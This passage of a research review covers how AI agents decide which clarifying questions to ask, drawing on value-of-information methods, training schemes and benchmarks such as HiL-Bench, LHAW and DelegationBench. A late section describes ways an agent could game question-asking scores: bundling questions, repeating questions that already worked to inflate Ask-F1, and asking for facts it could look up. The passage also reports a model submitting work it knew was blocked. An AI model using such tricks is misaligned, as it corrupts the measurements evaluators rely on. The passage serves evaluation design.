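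In one example from the paper, the VoI agent asked more questions when the stakes were higher. It stopped after eight questions about an animal, although it was only 55% confident, because another question would have added too little value to justify asking it. In a diagnosis, it continued past 90% confidence and had corrected a mistake by its thirteenth question. An agent that stopped at 90% confidence would have asked 17 questions about the animal and ended the diagnosis too early.

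The researchers report that VoI matched or beat the best tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. They don't list the 20, and their tables show an alternative ahead in five comparisons, three of them by small margins. The two larger gaps occurred when the penalty per question was high. With a penalty of 0.20 points per question, Gemini scored −0.96 using the VoI method, while an agent that asked nothing scored 0. A VoI agent asks only when the estimated gain exceeds the penalty, so with accurate estimates it should do at least as well on average as an agent that asks nothing. Gemini therefore probably overestimated the value of its questions.

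The method also relies on information that an agent often lacks. The researchers supplied the possibilities and the value of each correct result. In the database move, the agent would have to find the four open decisions and estimate the losses before it could use the method.

### Acting first and being corrected

REVOIR, which Nguyen-Hien and colleagues released in September 2026, has a language model write several possible meanings of a request, so it does not need a ready-made list of them. The model scores how well each meaning fits the conversation, and the program turns these scores into probabilities. The model also scores how well a proposed answer would serve each meaning, and REVOIR uses these scores in place of a known utility.

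REVOIR's main addition is a way to calculate the value of acting and being corrected. In simplified form, it compares:

Value of asking = expected result after the answer − burden of the question and answer

Value of acting = expected result now + chance of a correction × (expected result after the correction − burden of the correction)

It asks only if asking has the higher value.

Suppose an agent's default date format has a 0.5 probability of being wrong. Answering a question now or correcting the format tomorrow would each be a loss of 1 for the principal, and an uncorrected mistake would be a loss of 4. If nobody could correct the format, using the default would lose 2 on average and asking would lose 1, so the agent should ask. If the principal will correct it, using the default loses only 0.5 on average, because half the time there is nothing to correct, so the agent should use the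 default without asking.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues first tested REVOIR on ambiguous questions, such as who played Santa in *Miracle on 34th Street*, a film with several versions. Another language model played the user, and a judge scored the final answer from 0 to 1. The user could correct the answer in one version of the test but not in the other. The researchers also built REIGN, a variant that chooses questions by expected information gain (EIG) instead of VoI.

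The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, using the best-scoring setting of REVOIR and of REIGN in each version.

| Method | Score if the answer is final | Questions | Score if the user can correct it | Questions and corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers immediately | 0.495 | 0 | 0.495 | 0 |
| Reasons, then decides whether to ask | 0.541 | 3.8 | 0.568 | 5.1 |
| REIGN | 0.540 | 5.3 | 0.577 | 6.9 |
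| REVOIR | 0.553 | 5.6 | 0.569 | 3.6 |
| Sees the correct answer first | 0.619 | 0 | 0.619 | 0 |

The methods that asked questions had very similar scores. Human annotators saw no difference between the two answers in 39 of 96 pairs, and the judge agreed with them in 41 of the 57 pairs where they preferred one. A gap of 0.01 between scores is therefore weak evidence that one method gives better answers.

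When users could make corrections, REVOIR needed about half as many exchanges as REIGN for nearly the same score. At the most generous message-length setting, allowing corrections reduced REVOIR's questions from 5.6 to 2.6 per conversation, with users making 1.3 corrections. REIGN's questions fell only from 9.1 to 8.5, with 1.7 corrections.

REVOIR's measure of burden is crude, though. The user sets how many words they are willing to read and write per message, and any message within that limit counts as no burden, even if it interrupts them.

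The second test used simulated cooking tasks in which the user had unstated preferences, such as non-dairy milk. Without examples of other users, REVOIR satisfied 49.5% of the preferences of users it had not seen. An agent that always asked satisfied about as many, but it asked eleven times as many questions. With examples, REVOIR satisfied 56.0%. A model trained to ask questions in these tasks satisfied about 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions as REVOIR.

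The examples account for part of REVOIR's lead over the agent that always asked, since the two did equally well without them. REVOIR also applied a small penalty for each question, while the other agents had no such penalty. The test is good evidence that an agent can avoid many questions without satisfying fewer preferences, but it doesn't separate the effect of the VoI calculation from that of the rest of the system.

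### More reasoning, fewer questions

Longer reasoning does not necessarily lead a model to ask better questions. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues ran GPT-5.4-mini at five levels of reasoning effort, with a prompt that let it decide whether to ask. Above the "low" level, it asked for very few clarifications, and its answers did not consistently improve. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and Claude Haiku 4.5 showed broadly similar trends.

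The researchers suggest that the models used the extra reasoning to compose an answer rather than to consider whether they needed more information. This is plausible, because thinking longer cannot reveal which film a user had in mind. But these were small models with a generic prompt, and larger models may behave differently.

Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite often avoided the problem by answering several versions of the question at once. Asked about Santa, it listed the actors from the 1947 film, the 1994 remake and two television productions. With more than minimal reasoning, these immediate answers scored higher than any of the methods that asked questions. The judge did not penalize long answers, but a user would have to read about productions they hadn't asked about. This approach can work for factual questions, but not when an agent must choose between incompatible actions, such as keeping or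 deleting the old copy of a database.

### A VoI gate that made questions worse

In October 2026, Zhang and colleagues reported a much less encouraging result from adapting Dong and colleagues' method to customer service and online shopping. Their version, which they call a VoI gate, checks each optional question before the agent sends it. The model lists up to five interpretations of what the user needs, gives each a probability, proposes up to four questions and predicts the replies. The gate then approves the agent's question, replaces it with a better one or rejects it.

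The researchers compared an agent using this gate with one that had the same question budget but no gate. They ran GPT-4.1, GPT-5.4 and GPT-6 Astra in 3,438 sessions per budget. Both agents asked almost the same number of questions. The table shows each agent's average reward and a separate judge's rating of how valuable its questions were, both from 0 to 100.

| Question budget | Reward, plain agent | Reward, with gate | Question value, plain agent | Question value, with gate |
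|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50.9 | 46.5 | 78.1 | 67.8 |
| Two | 54.5 | 50.3 | 73.1 | 64.6 |
| Three | 56.2 | 51.4 | 71.4 | 63.7 |

The gate reduced both reward and question value at every budget. In an earlier run without a budget, its estimates for the questions it approved had a rank correlation of 0.00 with the judge's scores, so questions with higher estimates did not tend to score higher.

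A stricter threshold didn't solve the problem. In another test without a budget, raising it from 0.27 to 0.50 and blocking every rejected question reduced the average to 1.73 questions per session, but the agent earned 4.2 points less than a plain budgeted agent that took up the same amount of the user's attention.

The gate estimates how much an answer would raise the probability of the most likely interpretation, but it doesn't account for how much reward the agent would lose by choosing the wrong one. In the database move, a reliable answer would raise this probability by 0.5 for the date format, 0.4 for the old copy, 0.3 for the time zone and 0.1 for the email recipients. With its original threshold of 0.27, the gate would block the question about the recipients, which has the highest VoI, and approve the other three.

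The result is therefore evidence against this way of screening questions, but it does not refute VoI calculations that include the losses. Zhang and colleagues similarly note that they tested their own adaptation with three GPT models and one threshold under a budget. The zero correlation also covers only approved questions, and leaving out those with low estimates makes any relationship harder to detect. But this omission can't explain why the gate lowered the reward.

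Adding the losses might not be enough to fix the gate, because the probabilities could still be wrong. In the animal and diagnosis tasks, the agent had a complete list of possibilities, while a customer-service agent has to work out what a customer might need. It can also look up many answers with its tools, so a gate based only on what the user might say could let through a question the agent could have answered itself.

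REVOIR also had to generate its own list of possible meanings, and it performed well. But in its tests only the user could say which meaning was correct, and its calculation included a predicted reward. A useful next experiment would be to add predicted rewards to the gate and rerun it on the same customer-service tasks.

### Training with rewards for information

Calculations like these also take time. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (Kriz, Berthon and colleagues, 2026) reports that BED-LLM, which calculates the expected information gain of several questions at every turn, took 2,376 seconds per game of 20 Questions, compared with 39 seconds for a model trained in advance to ask informative questions.

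One way to train such a model is *reinforcement learning*, in which the model tries many questions, a program gives each a reward, and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. If the reward is EIG, which ignores the stakes, the model may learn to ignore them too. EIG is also never negative, so a model rewarded for its total EIG has no reason to stop asking unless each question carries a penalty or the number of questions is capped.

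*Amortising Bayesian Experimental Design for Sequential Information Gathering in LLMs* trains models using expected information gain (EIG) combined with a reward for winning. In its version of 20 Questions, a correct guess earned 5 points, and each turn without one lost 1 point. This training more than doubled the success rate of a model with 7 billion parameters. A model twice that size gained only 4.2 percentage points on animals and 1.8 on plants.

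The smaller model also learned to make specific guesses earlier. This is sensible in this game because a wrong guess loses no more than any other question, but it could be dangerous in an agent whose wrong guess would delete a database.

The source of the probabilities also matters during training. The same paper calculates EIG from the trained model's own beliefs, so the model can earn a high reward for a question that neatly divides a list of wrong possibilities. Kriz and colleagues instead used a fixed list of 200 animals and had GPT-5 predict the answers. They trained both the model's questions and its reasoning before each one. Without this training, reasoning lowered the model's success rate in every category, but the trained model did better on animals and on plants, celebrities and countries, which it had not trained on.

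Training on a fixed list can still make a model worse at choosing questions. When the researchers trained a model on a list that contained only mammals, "Is it a mammal?" earned almost no reward, because the answer was always yes. In games that included other animals, this model did worse on non-mammals than a model with no training, and worse on mammals than a model trained on a broader list. An agent trained only on requests with unclear dates might similarly fail to ask who should receive an email.

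*Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) applies this kind of reward to agents that use tools to search databases, modify orders or book services. The reward favours questions that reduce uncertainty about the user's goal and make later tool use more reliable. In interactive tests, the trained agents succeeded more often and needed very few extra exchanges. Tying the reward to tool use should discourage questions that are informative but irrelevant. But an agent could still learn to ask the user for information it could look up, unless the reward favours looking it up.

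Information gain can also be used to select training examples. *CLAIM* (2026) describes a system that generates several clarifying questions for a request and compares the model's possible answers before and after clarification. It groups answers with similar meanings and keeps the question that most reduces the entropy across the groups. This method favours questions that make the model's answers agree, but those answers may still be wrong if the model confidently misinterprets the user's reply.

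### Training with a checklist

*When and What to Ask* (2026) introduces AskBench, a test of clarifying questions, and a training method based on rubrics (written scoring criteria). Each task has explicit *checkpoints* listing the missing information. The training encourages the model to ask targeted questions about that information before it answers. According to Zhang and colleagues, the training also penalizes untargeted questions.

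In AskBench, a language model acts as both judge and user. It decides whether the tested model's reply is a request for clarification, answers as the user would, and scores the final answer. In tasks with missing information, it reveals only what the tested model explicitly asked for, so a vague request for "more details" should be less useful than a question about a specific missing detail.

Checkpoints help identify relevant questions, but not which of them are worth asking. If a checklist for the database move gave equal credit for all four open decisions, a model could get full marks only by asking about every one, including the date format. This could encourage it to ask too many questions or pack several into one long message. A model could also learn to ask by habit if most of its training tasks had something missing. Giving more credit to checkpoints with a higher VoI and including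 tasks that need no questions would reduce these risks.

### Imitating a Bayesian questioner

A model can also learn by copying a program that already asks good questions. In *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, Li, Chang and Garcia (2026) built a teacher program that updates its probabilities after every answer and then asks the question with the highest EIG. They generated thousands of practice problems and trained Llama 3.1 8B to reproduce the teacher's questions and final decisions.

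The model learned three tasks. In the first, it worked out three hidden logic circuits by testing their outputs. In the second, it compared pairs of films to learn a user's tastes and then recommended a film. The third was a word game with feedback on each letter. One version of the model copied only the teacher's questions and decisions, while another also learned to write down the teacher's beliefs before acting.

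| Result | Before training | Copies questions and decisions | Also copies beliefs | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three circuits correct | 0% | 92.0% | 92.7% | 100% |
| Recommends the user's best film | 3.2% | 8.5% | 34.5% | 41.0% |
| Average attempts to find the word | 32.0 | 19.2 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

In the film task, the model that copied only the teacher's questions and decisions learned to collect useful information but not how to use it. It rarely recommended the best film, and giving it the teacher's questions and answers hardly helped. But when the researchers calculated the best recommendation from the answers the model had collected itself, they recovered much of the teacher's success. Writing down beliefs gave the model a way to keep track of what the answers implied.

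The choice of teacher also mattered. In the circuit task, learning from a teacher that chose questions by EIG instead of at random raised the success rate by 42 percentage points. Students taught by Llama 3.1 70B, a much larger language model, learned to write questions in the correct format but almost never solved the task.

Imitation rewards the student model for writing what its teacher would write, so the student inherits the teacher's weaknesses, including its failure to account for stakes. It also doesn't learn to recover from mistakes that the teacher never makes. In about 2% of word games, the student wrongly removed the secret word from its list, then repeated the same guess until it ran out of attempts. An agent moving a database might similarly rule out the option the principal wants and never reconsider it.

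### Whether the skill carries over to new tasks

Li and colleagues also trained models on two of the three tasks and tested them on the third. In all three combinations, any improvement on the third task was small enough to be chance, and in one combination the training made performance worse. The models had learned procedures for particular puzzles rather than a general ability to choose informative questions.

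Other results are more positive. Kriz and colleagues trained a separate model on 20 Questions games about diseases, then tested it on simulated conversations with patients. After five questions, another model chose a diagnosis from the information collected. Training raised the number of correct diagnoses from 86 to 90 out of 95 in dermatology, and from 78 to 83 out of 92 in specialties the model had not trained on. These gains are encouraging but uncertain, because they are only four and five cases.

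The same medical benchmark was a harder test for the model trained with EIG and a reward for winning, because its training games did not focus on medicine. The 7-billion-parameter version improved from 46.7% to 47.6%, and the larger version barely changed, from 54.1% to 54.2%. The larger version also became slightly more likely to commit to a wrong answer.

Transfer seems more likely when the new task resembles the old one. Guessing a disease and interviewing a patient both involve asking questions in ordinary language to narrow down a list of diagnoses. Logic circuits and word games have much less in common. The models and training methods also differed, so similarity may not be the whole explanation.

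An agent that moves databases would probably need practice on similar work, with training rewards that reflect how much damage each mistake does. It cannot learn this from games of 20 Questions, because every wrong guess counts the same.

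## What current benchmarks of question asking measure and find

Benchmarks of question asking differ in what they count as a good question. Some reward asking for the one fact a problem lacks. Others reward questions that resolve a known gap in a larger task, or questions whose answers improve the final result. An agent with a tight question budget needs to choose the questions that prevent the most loss, but few benchmarks test this.

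### One missing fact

*QuestBench* defines question asking the most narrowly. Each problem can be solved with one more fact, and the model picks from a list the question that would supply it. In the logic problems, the model reads rules about an imaginary person, Alice, such as that she is stubborn if she is jittery and strange. It then has to find the fact that would settle, for example, whether she is pleasant. The planning problems involve stacking blocks without fully knowing how they are arranged at the start. Two more sets use school mathematics, written either in words or as equations.

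When the benchmark came out in March 2025, the best scores were 49.9% on logic, by o1-preview, and 47.3% on planning, by an experimental Gemini 2.0 model. Both models scored between 85% and 98% on the mathematics problems. The logic and planning problems have about 40 options on average, so guessing rarely works, but a conventional program running a simple search ten steps deep scored 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning.

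Models often chose the wrong question to ask about problems they could solve once given the missing fact. Counting only those problems raised accuracy at choosing the question by at most about one percentage point on logic. On planning, it raised the Gemini model's accuracy from 47.3% to 53.8%.

These scores are a poor guide to the models of late 2026, because the newest Gemini model in the study dates from January 2025. Later work has mostly made the task harder. MT-InfoSeek includes problems that lack several facts. *When and What to Ask* turns QuestBench's mathematics problems into conversations in which the model must write its own question. Training raised a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on these conversations from 32.0% to 53.9%.

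Picking from a list leaves much of an agent's job untested. The model can guess from the list that something is missing. One answer is also always enough, so the model never has to give up one useful question to ask another.

### Blockers that appear during the work

*HIL-BENCH (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), has 300 tasks. Half call for changes to a software project, and half call for a database query. Annotators inserted three to five *blockers* into each task, for a total of 1,131. A blocker is a piece of missing, ambiguous or contradictory information that the agent must resolve to finish. For example, a request might mention "quick pit stops" without defining "quick", or ask about schools in northern California but name schools in the south.

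Under the annotators' rules, a wrong guess about a blocker had to ruin the result, the agent had to be unable to guess or look up the answer, and resolving one blocker could not give away another. The researchers kept only tasks that reference models passed at most 5% of the time without asking, and that at least one model usually passed when given all the answers.

The agent asks its questions through a tool. A language model compares each question with the list of blockers and returns either the exact answer or the words "irrelevant question". A question that covers two blockers resolves only one of them.

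Agents discover most blockers only during the work. When the researchers gave Claude Opus 4.6 the descriptions of the database tasks but no way to inspect the databases, the share of blockers it resolved fell from 61% to 11%. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the two conflicting statements often both appear in the description. An agent that had to ask all its questions before starting the work would therefore miss most of what it needed.

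The benchmark's main score, *Ask-F1*, combines *precision* (the share of the agent's questions that target a blocker) and *recall* (the share of blockers that the agent resolves).

Ask-F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose a task has five blockers, and an agent asks 50 questions, four of which are relevant and each resolve a different blocker. Its recall is 4/5 = 80%, but its precision is 4/50 = 8%, so its Ask-F1 is 2 × 0.08 × 0.8 / 0.88 = 14.5%. The ordinary average of precision and recall would be 44%. If the agent had resolved the same four blockers with five questions, its Ask-F1 would be 80%.

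The table shows how four models did. A model succeeds if at least one of its three attempts passes.

| Model and type of task | Success with full information | Success when it has to ask | Recall | Precision | Ask-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6, database | 90.7% | 39.3% | 61.2% | 54.3% | 57.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, database | 88.7% | 35.3% | 59.2% | 35.6% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5.4, database | 86.0% | 17.3% | 22.7% | 54.3% | 32.1% |
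| GPT-5.3 Codex, database | 86.0% | 5.3% | 14.0% | 55.3% | 22.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software | 69.1% | 9.4% | 34.6% | 26.3% | 29.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, software | 84.7% | 5.3% | 36.2% | 47.5% | 41.1% |
| GPT-5.4, software | 67.3% | 1.3% | 27.0% | 52.3% | 35.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex, software | 67.3% | 2.0% | 23.5% | 56.5% | 33.2% |

The low success rates partly reflect the all-or-nothing design, in which missing even one blocker fails the attempt. Suppose an agent resolves each of four blockers with probability 0.61, independently of the others. It will resolve all four in only 14% of attempts, and in at least one of three attempts 36% of the time. The second figure is close to Claude's 39.3% on the database tasks, where Claude was finding most of the blockers.

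The models failed in different ways. On the database tasks, which had four blockers on average, GPT-5.3 Codex asked 1.0 question per task and GPT-5.4 asked 1.7, too few to resolve every blocker. Gemini asked 6.6, but only about a third were relevant.

Trinh and colleagues also report that Claude often recognised it was stuck and submitted its work anyway. On the database tasks, this accounted for 45% of its failures in one category when it could not ask questions. When it could ask, the share was 40%, not far above GPT-5.3 Codex's 35%, but these two percentages come from only 20 and 34 failures respectively.

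### Training on blockers

The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train Qwen3 32B, an open model, on 120 tasks of one type. The model earned 0.3 points for each question that targeted a blocker and lost 0.1 for each that was irrelevant or repeated an earlier one. At the end of a task, it also earned points equal to the share of blockers it had found. On 30 held-out tasks of the same type, its precision, recall and success rate improved. Training on database tasks also improved its questions on software tasks, and vice versa, though by less.

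Trinh and colleagues conclude that the model learned a general skill of detecting uncertainty it cannot resolve. The transfer supports this, and the higher precision suggests that the model didn't just ask more often. But every task has at least three blockers, so the model could also have learned that something is always missing. In a task with four blockers, finding a new one earns 0.3 + 0.25 = 0.55 points, so a question is worthwhile if it has more than about a 15% chance of finding one. The benchmark has no tasks with nothing missing, so we can't tell how often the trained model would ask when it didn't need to.

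### Scores of newer models

Newer models score much higher. By early December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* with 79.67%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.33%. GPT-6 Astra scored 65.32% and Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38.33%. These appear to be success rates over three attempts. The original paper reported 24% for Claude Opus 4.6 across both types of task, so it is safer to compare leaderboard scores with each other than with the paper's.

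Weak programming is probably not the main cause of the remaining failures on software tasks. Scale Labs reports that the best models solve about 99% of fully specified tasks in a later version of SWE-Bench Pro, the benchmark that supplied HiL-Bench's software tasks.

The leaderboard's scores do not show how many questions the new models ask. A model that passes 80% of tasks must resolve every blocker in most of them, but it could ask five questions per task or fifty, and the difference would matter a great deal to a busy principal.

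A high score also doesn't guarantee that a model will ask in other settings. HiL-Bench tells the agent that a knowledgeable person is available and that it should ask when it cannot resolve something. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that operate a computer for users with different habits. On information tasks, where users most often left requirements unsaid, GPT-6 Astra asked a clarifying question in 23.0% of cases, Claude Opus 5.5 in 11.8%, and no other model in more than 5%.

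Of the 609 questions that all models in that benchmark asked, only 24% were about something the user had left out, while 53% were about something the user had already stated. Some of the latter may have been reasonable confirmations, since some users had asked to review the work before the agent acted.

### Questions that improve the result

Pu and colleagues judge questions by how much the answers improve the agent's work. Their benchmark, LHAW, is the collection of incomplete tasks that Gulati and colleagues used to study timing. Each task lacks one or two pieces of information. A missing piece may be a goal, a constraint, an input or *context*, which is background knowledge such as who is on "the team" that should receive a report.

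Pu and colleagues sort the tasks by the results of several attempts without the missing information:

- A task is *outcome-critical* if every attempt fails.
- It is *divergent* if some attempts succeed and the results vary.
- It is *benign* if every attempt succeeds.

If every attempt fails with the same result, a language model checks whether the agents completed a different but valid task. If they did, the researchers discard the case. The final set has 121 outcome-critical, 94 divergent and 70 benign tasks.

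This method tests importance directly instead of relying on someone's opinion, but the label depends on which agent attempts the task. On code repair, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 45% of the outcome-critical tasks without asking, while GPT-5.2 solved none. Some labels will therefore go out of date as models get better at filling gaps on their own.

*Gain per question* is the increase in the success rate, in percentage points, divided by the number of questions the agent asked in all its runs. On the tool-use tasks from MCP-Atlas, Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 39% of tasks when it couldn't ask questions and 71% when it could. It asked 186 questions in 300 runs, so its gain per question was 32/186 = 0.17 percentage points.

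| Model | MCP-Atlas: runs with a question | Gain in points | Gain per question | SWE-Bench Pro: runs with a question | Gain in points | Gain per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 32 | 0.07 | 81% | 22 | 0.08 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 32 | 0.17 | 11% | 0 | 0.00 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 31 | 0.15 | – | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 26 | 0.16 | 12% | 4 | 0.06 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 21 | 0.15 | 0% | −1 | 0.00 |

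Pu and colleagues conclude that GPT-5.2 asks too much and the Gemini models ask too little. The MCP-Atlas results support the claim about GPT-5.2, which gained no more than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did but asked more than twice as many questions. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, GPT-5.2 was the only model that asked often and the only one that gained more than 4 points. Asking often may therefore be wasteful in one kind of work but useful in another.

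An average over all questions can also mislead. On the office tasks from TheAgentCompany, Gemini 3 Pro had the highest gain per question, 0.24, but it asked in only 18% of runs and gained less in total than GPT-5.2.

A principal deciding whether to allow more questions needs to know what the extra ones would add. Some evidence comes from an experiment on MCP-Atlas in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told different things about its user. The gains were in partial progress on the tasks rather than full success.

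| What the model knew about the user | Questions | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy and not to be disturbed over details | 124 | 16.7 |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 |
| Waiting beside it to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 |

Going from 124 questions to 186 added 6.6 points, or about 0.11 per question. The next 80 questions added only 2.3 points, or about 0.03 each. The figures come from separate sets of runs, so some of the difference may be chance, but it suggests that the model drops its less useful questions first when the user seems busy.

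### Users who give poor answers

The simulated users in HiL-Bench and LHAW know the missing information and supply it when the agent asks about it. Real people are often less helpful. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) contains 6,120 short conversations with six types of simulated user, who reply precisely, reply vaguely, go off topic, contradict themselves, give false information or refuse to say more. At each turn, the model has to ask a question or answer the original request. The benchmark generally treats answering as correct after a precise reply or a refusal, and asking again as correct after any other reply.

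Across ten models, average accuracy ranged from 57.9% to 77.1%. Eight models did worst with users who refused to answer, because the models kept asking. Gemini 2.5 Flash made the right choice with these users only 14.5% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, by contrast, tended to answer whatever the user had said, so it was right 96.6% of the time with precise users but only 36.5% with vague ones.

The choices this benchmark counts as correct suit a conversation better than an agent's work. If the principal refuses to say whether to delete a database, the agent should keep the data rather than make its best guess. A vague reply is also more of a problem under a question budget, because asking again uses up a question the agent could have asked about another decision.

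### Gaps that all count the same

These benchmarks test whether an agent can detect gaps, which it must do before it can rank them. But their designs reveal little about whether it would ask about the right gaps first.

| Benchmark | Gaps in each task | Some tasks need no question | Importance of gaps varies |
|---|---|---|---|
| *QuestBench* | One | Yes, in planning | No |
| HiL-Bench | Three to five | No | No |
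| LHAW | One or two | Yes | Mainly between tasks |

Ask-F1 gives every blocker the same weight. Suppose the four open decisions in the database move were blockers. An agent that asked about the email recipients and the time zone would have a precision of 100% and a recall of 50%, for an Ask-F1 of 67%. An agent that asked about the date format and the old copy would also score 67%, even though, with the original losses, asking about the recipients and the time zone removes four times as much expected loss. An agent that asked about all four would score 100%.

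HiL-Bench's success rate cannot separate the two pairs either. Each task has at least three blockers and the agent must resolve all of them, so an agent with a budget of two questions would fail almost every task whichever two it asked. The answers are highly complementary, since on a task with four blockers, three answers do not raise the success rate without the fourth.

LHAW contains important and unimportant gaps, but each task has at most two, so the agent has little to rank. Pu and colleagues use their importance scores only to choose what to remove, not to evaluate the agent's questions. *When and What to Ask* describes an older benchmark, IN3, that labels missing details by importance. Those labels could support a weighted score, but the paper used IN3 only to check whether models asked about vague tasks and responded directly to clear ones.

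Other tests include some of the missing features. Zhang and colleagues cap the number of questions and tell the agent to ask them where the answer would change what it does, but they do not vary the stakes of the missing details. Liu and colleagues include a separate category of irreversible, high-stakes actions, but each task tests a single decision to act or hold back.

### A benchmark that varies stakes and reversibility

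*DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) varies stakes and reversibility one at a time to test whether models respond to each. Each of its 156 short scenarios describes an instruction and one proposed action. The model can act, ask for permission, ask for a missing fact, or refuse. In twelve pairs of scenarios, the two versions differ in whether the action can be undone. For example, one moves a file to the trash and the other deletes it permanently. In another twelve pairs, they differ in how serious a mistake would be.

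Ten models judged every scenario five times. Making an action irreversible reduced how often they chose to act by 16.7 to 63.3 percentage points, depending on the model. Raising the stakes reduced it by 0 to 65 points. Whether other people would see the result made almost no difference for most models, although the earlier study of students and their emails suggested that it may matter to people.

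High agreement with human annotators did not guarantee that a model responded to the stakes. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite matched the majority view of three annotators more often than any other model, at 73.4%, but it acted at the same rate in both halves of each of the twelve stakes pairs. A crude keyword rule matched the annotators 69.1% of the time, more often than eight of the ten models.

The size of these effects is uncertain because 13 of the 24 stakes and reversibility pairs also changed something else, such as whether the task could succeed. When Pochampally excluded those, leaving only 11 pairs across both features, GPT-5.6 Sol's response to higher stakes fell from 41.7 to 12.0 points, while Claude Opus 4.8's rose to 100. The benchmark also tests permission for one action at a time, so a model never has to choose between two questions.

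Every model asked the user less often when it had to carry out a task than when it judged a proposed action. Pochampally turned 48 of the scenarios into tasks with simulated tools, including one for asking the user. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite went from asking in 47.5% of cases to 4.2%. The cause is unclear because the two versions differed in several ways, including that the model now had to come up with the action itself. But a benchmark that has models rank questions outside a task could overestimate how well they would choose questions during one.

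## Scoring question choice without rewarding interrogation

If a benchmark counts only successful tasks and does not penalize questions, the best strategy is *interrogation*, which means asking about most or all open decisions regardless of how useful the answers would be. A benchmark that only deducts points for questions would instead reward asking none. In practice, interrogation may help less than expected. *Asking What Matters* (2026) found that success on software tasks levelled off as models asked more questions, while the share of questions the user could answer fell. But a score based on success alone would still not penalize the extra questions.

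A better score adds together the expected loss that remains after an agent's questions and the burden of asking them.

### Four agents on the database move

Suppose each question in the database move adds a penalty of 3 units and there is no cap on the number of questions. Staff can reset the scheduled jobs, so the answers are worth 20 for the email recipients, 6 for the old copy, 2.55 for the time zone and 2 for the date format. The table compares four agents that ask different questions. A lower total is better.

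| What the agent asks about | Expected loss left | Price of questions | Total | Ask-F1 | Chance that all four choices are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30.55 | 0 | 30.55 | 0% | 13% |
| All four decisions | 0 | 12 | 12 | 100% | 100% |
| Recipients and old copy | 4.55 | 6 | 10.55 | 67% | 35% |
| Time zone and date format | 26 | 6 | 32 | 67% | 36% |

The agent that asks about the recipients and the old copy has the best total. The agent that asks about the time zone and the date format does worse than one that asks nothing, because its questions incur a penalty of 6 units and remove only 4.55 units of expected loss.

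The last two columns rank the agents differently. When all four decisions count as blockers, Ask-F1 again ranks the interrogator first and gives the same score to the two agents that ask two questions each. A success rate that requires every choice to be right puts those two in the wrong order, because it penalises an unwelcome date format as much as an email to the wrong customers. Gain per question is flawed because it would favour asking only about the recipients, even if the other questions put no burden on the principal.

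### When every gap is critical

Ask-F1 works better on its original tasks. Trinh and colleagues kept only blockers that would ruin the result, so an agent should ask about all of them, and giving them equal weight does no harm.

Suppose annotators applied a similar rule to the database move and kept only the recipients and the old copy as blockers. The interrogator's precision would fall to 50% and its Ask-F1 to 67%, while the agent that asked about just those two would score 100%. This would rank the two agents correctly. However, yes-or-no labels don't show that the recipients matter more than the old copy, and which details should count as blockers depends on the penalty per question. If the penalty were 2.2 instead of 3, the time zone would also be worth asking about.

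### Ways to game a score

An agent can evade a limit on messages by putting several questions in one message. If the benchmark applies a penalty of 3 per message, asking about all four decisions at once incurs a penalty of 3, compared with 12 if the same penalty applies per question.

Zhang and colleagues found that 64.1% of messages contained more than one question under a cap of one message, compared with 52.5% without a cap. The cap still reduced messages by 70% and individual questions by 68%. Models also bundle questions when there is no cap. Pu and colleagues found that poor question quality, mainly due to compound questions, was the most common fault in their tests and affected 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs in which the model asked anything. A benchmark can penalize each question in a message, but it then needs a classifier to separate the questions.

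An agent can also raise its score by rewording a question that has already worked, because Ask-F1's precision counts every relevant question, including repeats. Suppose an agent resolves four blockers with four questions and also asks four irrelevant ones. Its precision is 50% and its Ask-F1 is 67%. If it then asks each relevant question three more times, 16 of its 20 questions are relevant, and its Ask-F1 rises to 89%. If only the first question about each blocker counted as relevant, its Ask-F1 would instead fall to 33%. The reward that Trinh and colleagues used for training does penalize repeats, but the published score does not.

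An agent can also ask for things it could look up. If the score measures only success, asking saves the agent work without risking a lower score, especially if the simulated user knows the whole task. HiL-Bench prevents this by answering only questions about blockers, whose answers the agent cannot find anywhere else. However, it also counts a sensible question as irrelevant if the annotators did not foresee it.

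Some simulated users reward vague questions. In Zhang and colleagues' research test, the user held 2 to 20 hidden clues. A targeted question got the matching clue, but a broad request got the strongest clue the user had not yet revealed. An agent could therefore do well by repeatedly asking "What else do you remember?" without working out what it needed.

Finally, an agent may ask a good question and ignore the reply. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (2026) tests for this at a series of checkpoints that an agent must get past. One of its measures is the share of checkpoints where the agent asked the right question and then got past, out of those where it asked anything. Because the measure leaves out checkpoints where the agent stayed silent, an agent can get a perfect score by asking only once, at the easiest checkpoint.

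### Scoring what the questions are worth

A benchmark could resist these tricks by using tasks like the database move, with several gaps, a stated loss for each wrong choice, and a hard cap on questions that is too low to cover every gap. With a cap of two, an agent can't interrogate the principal and can do well only by choosing the right two questions.

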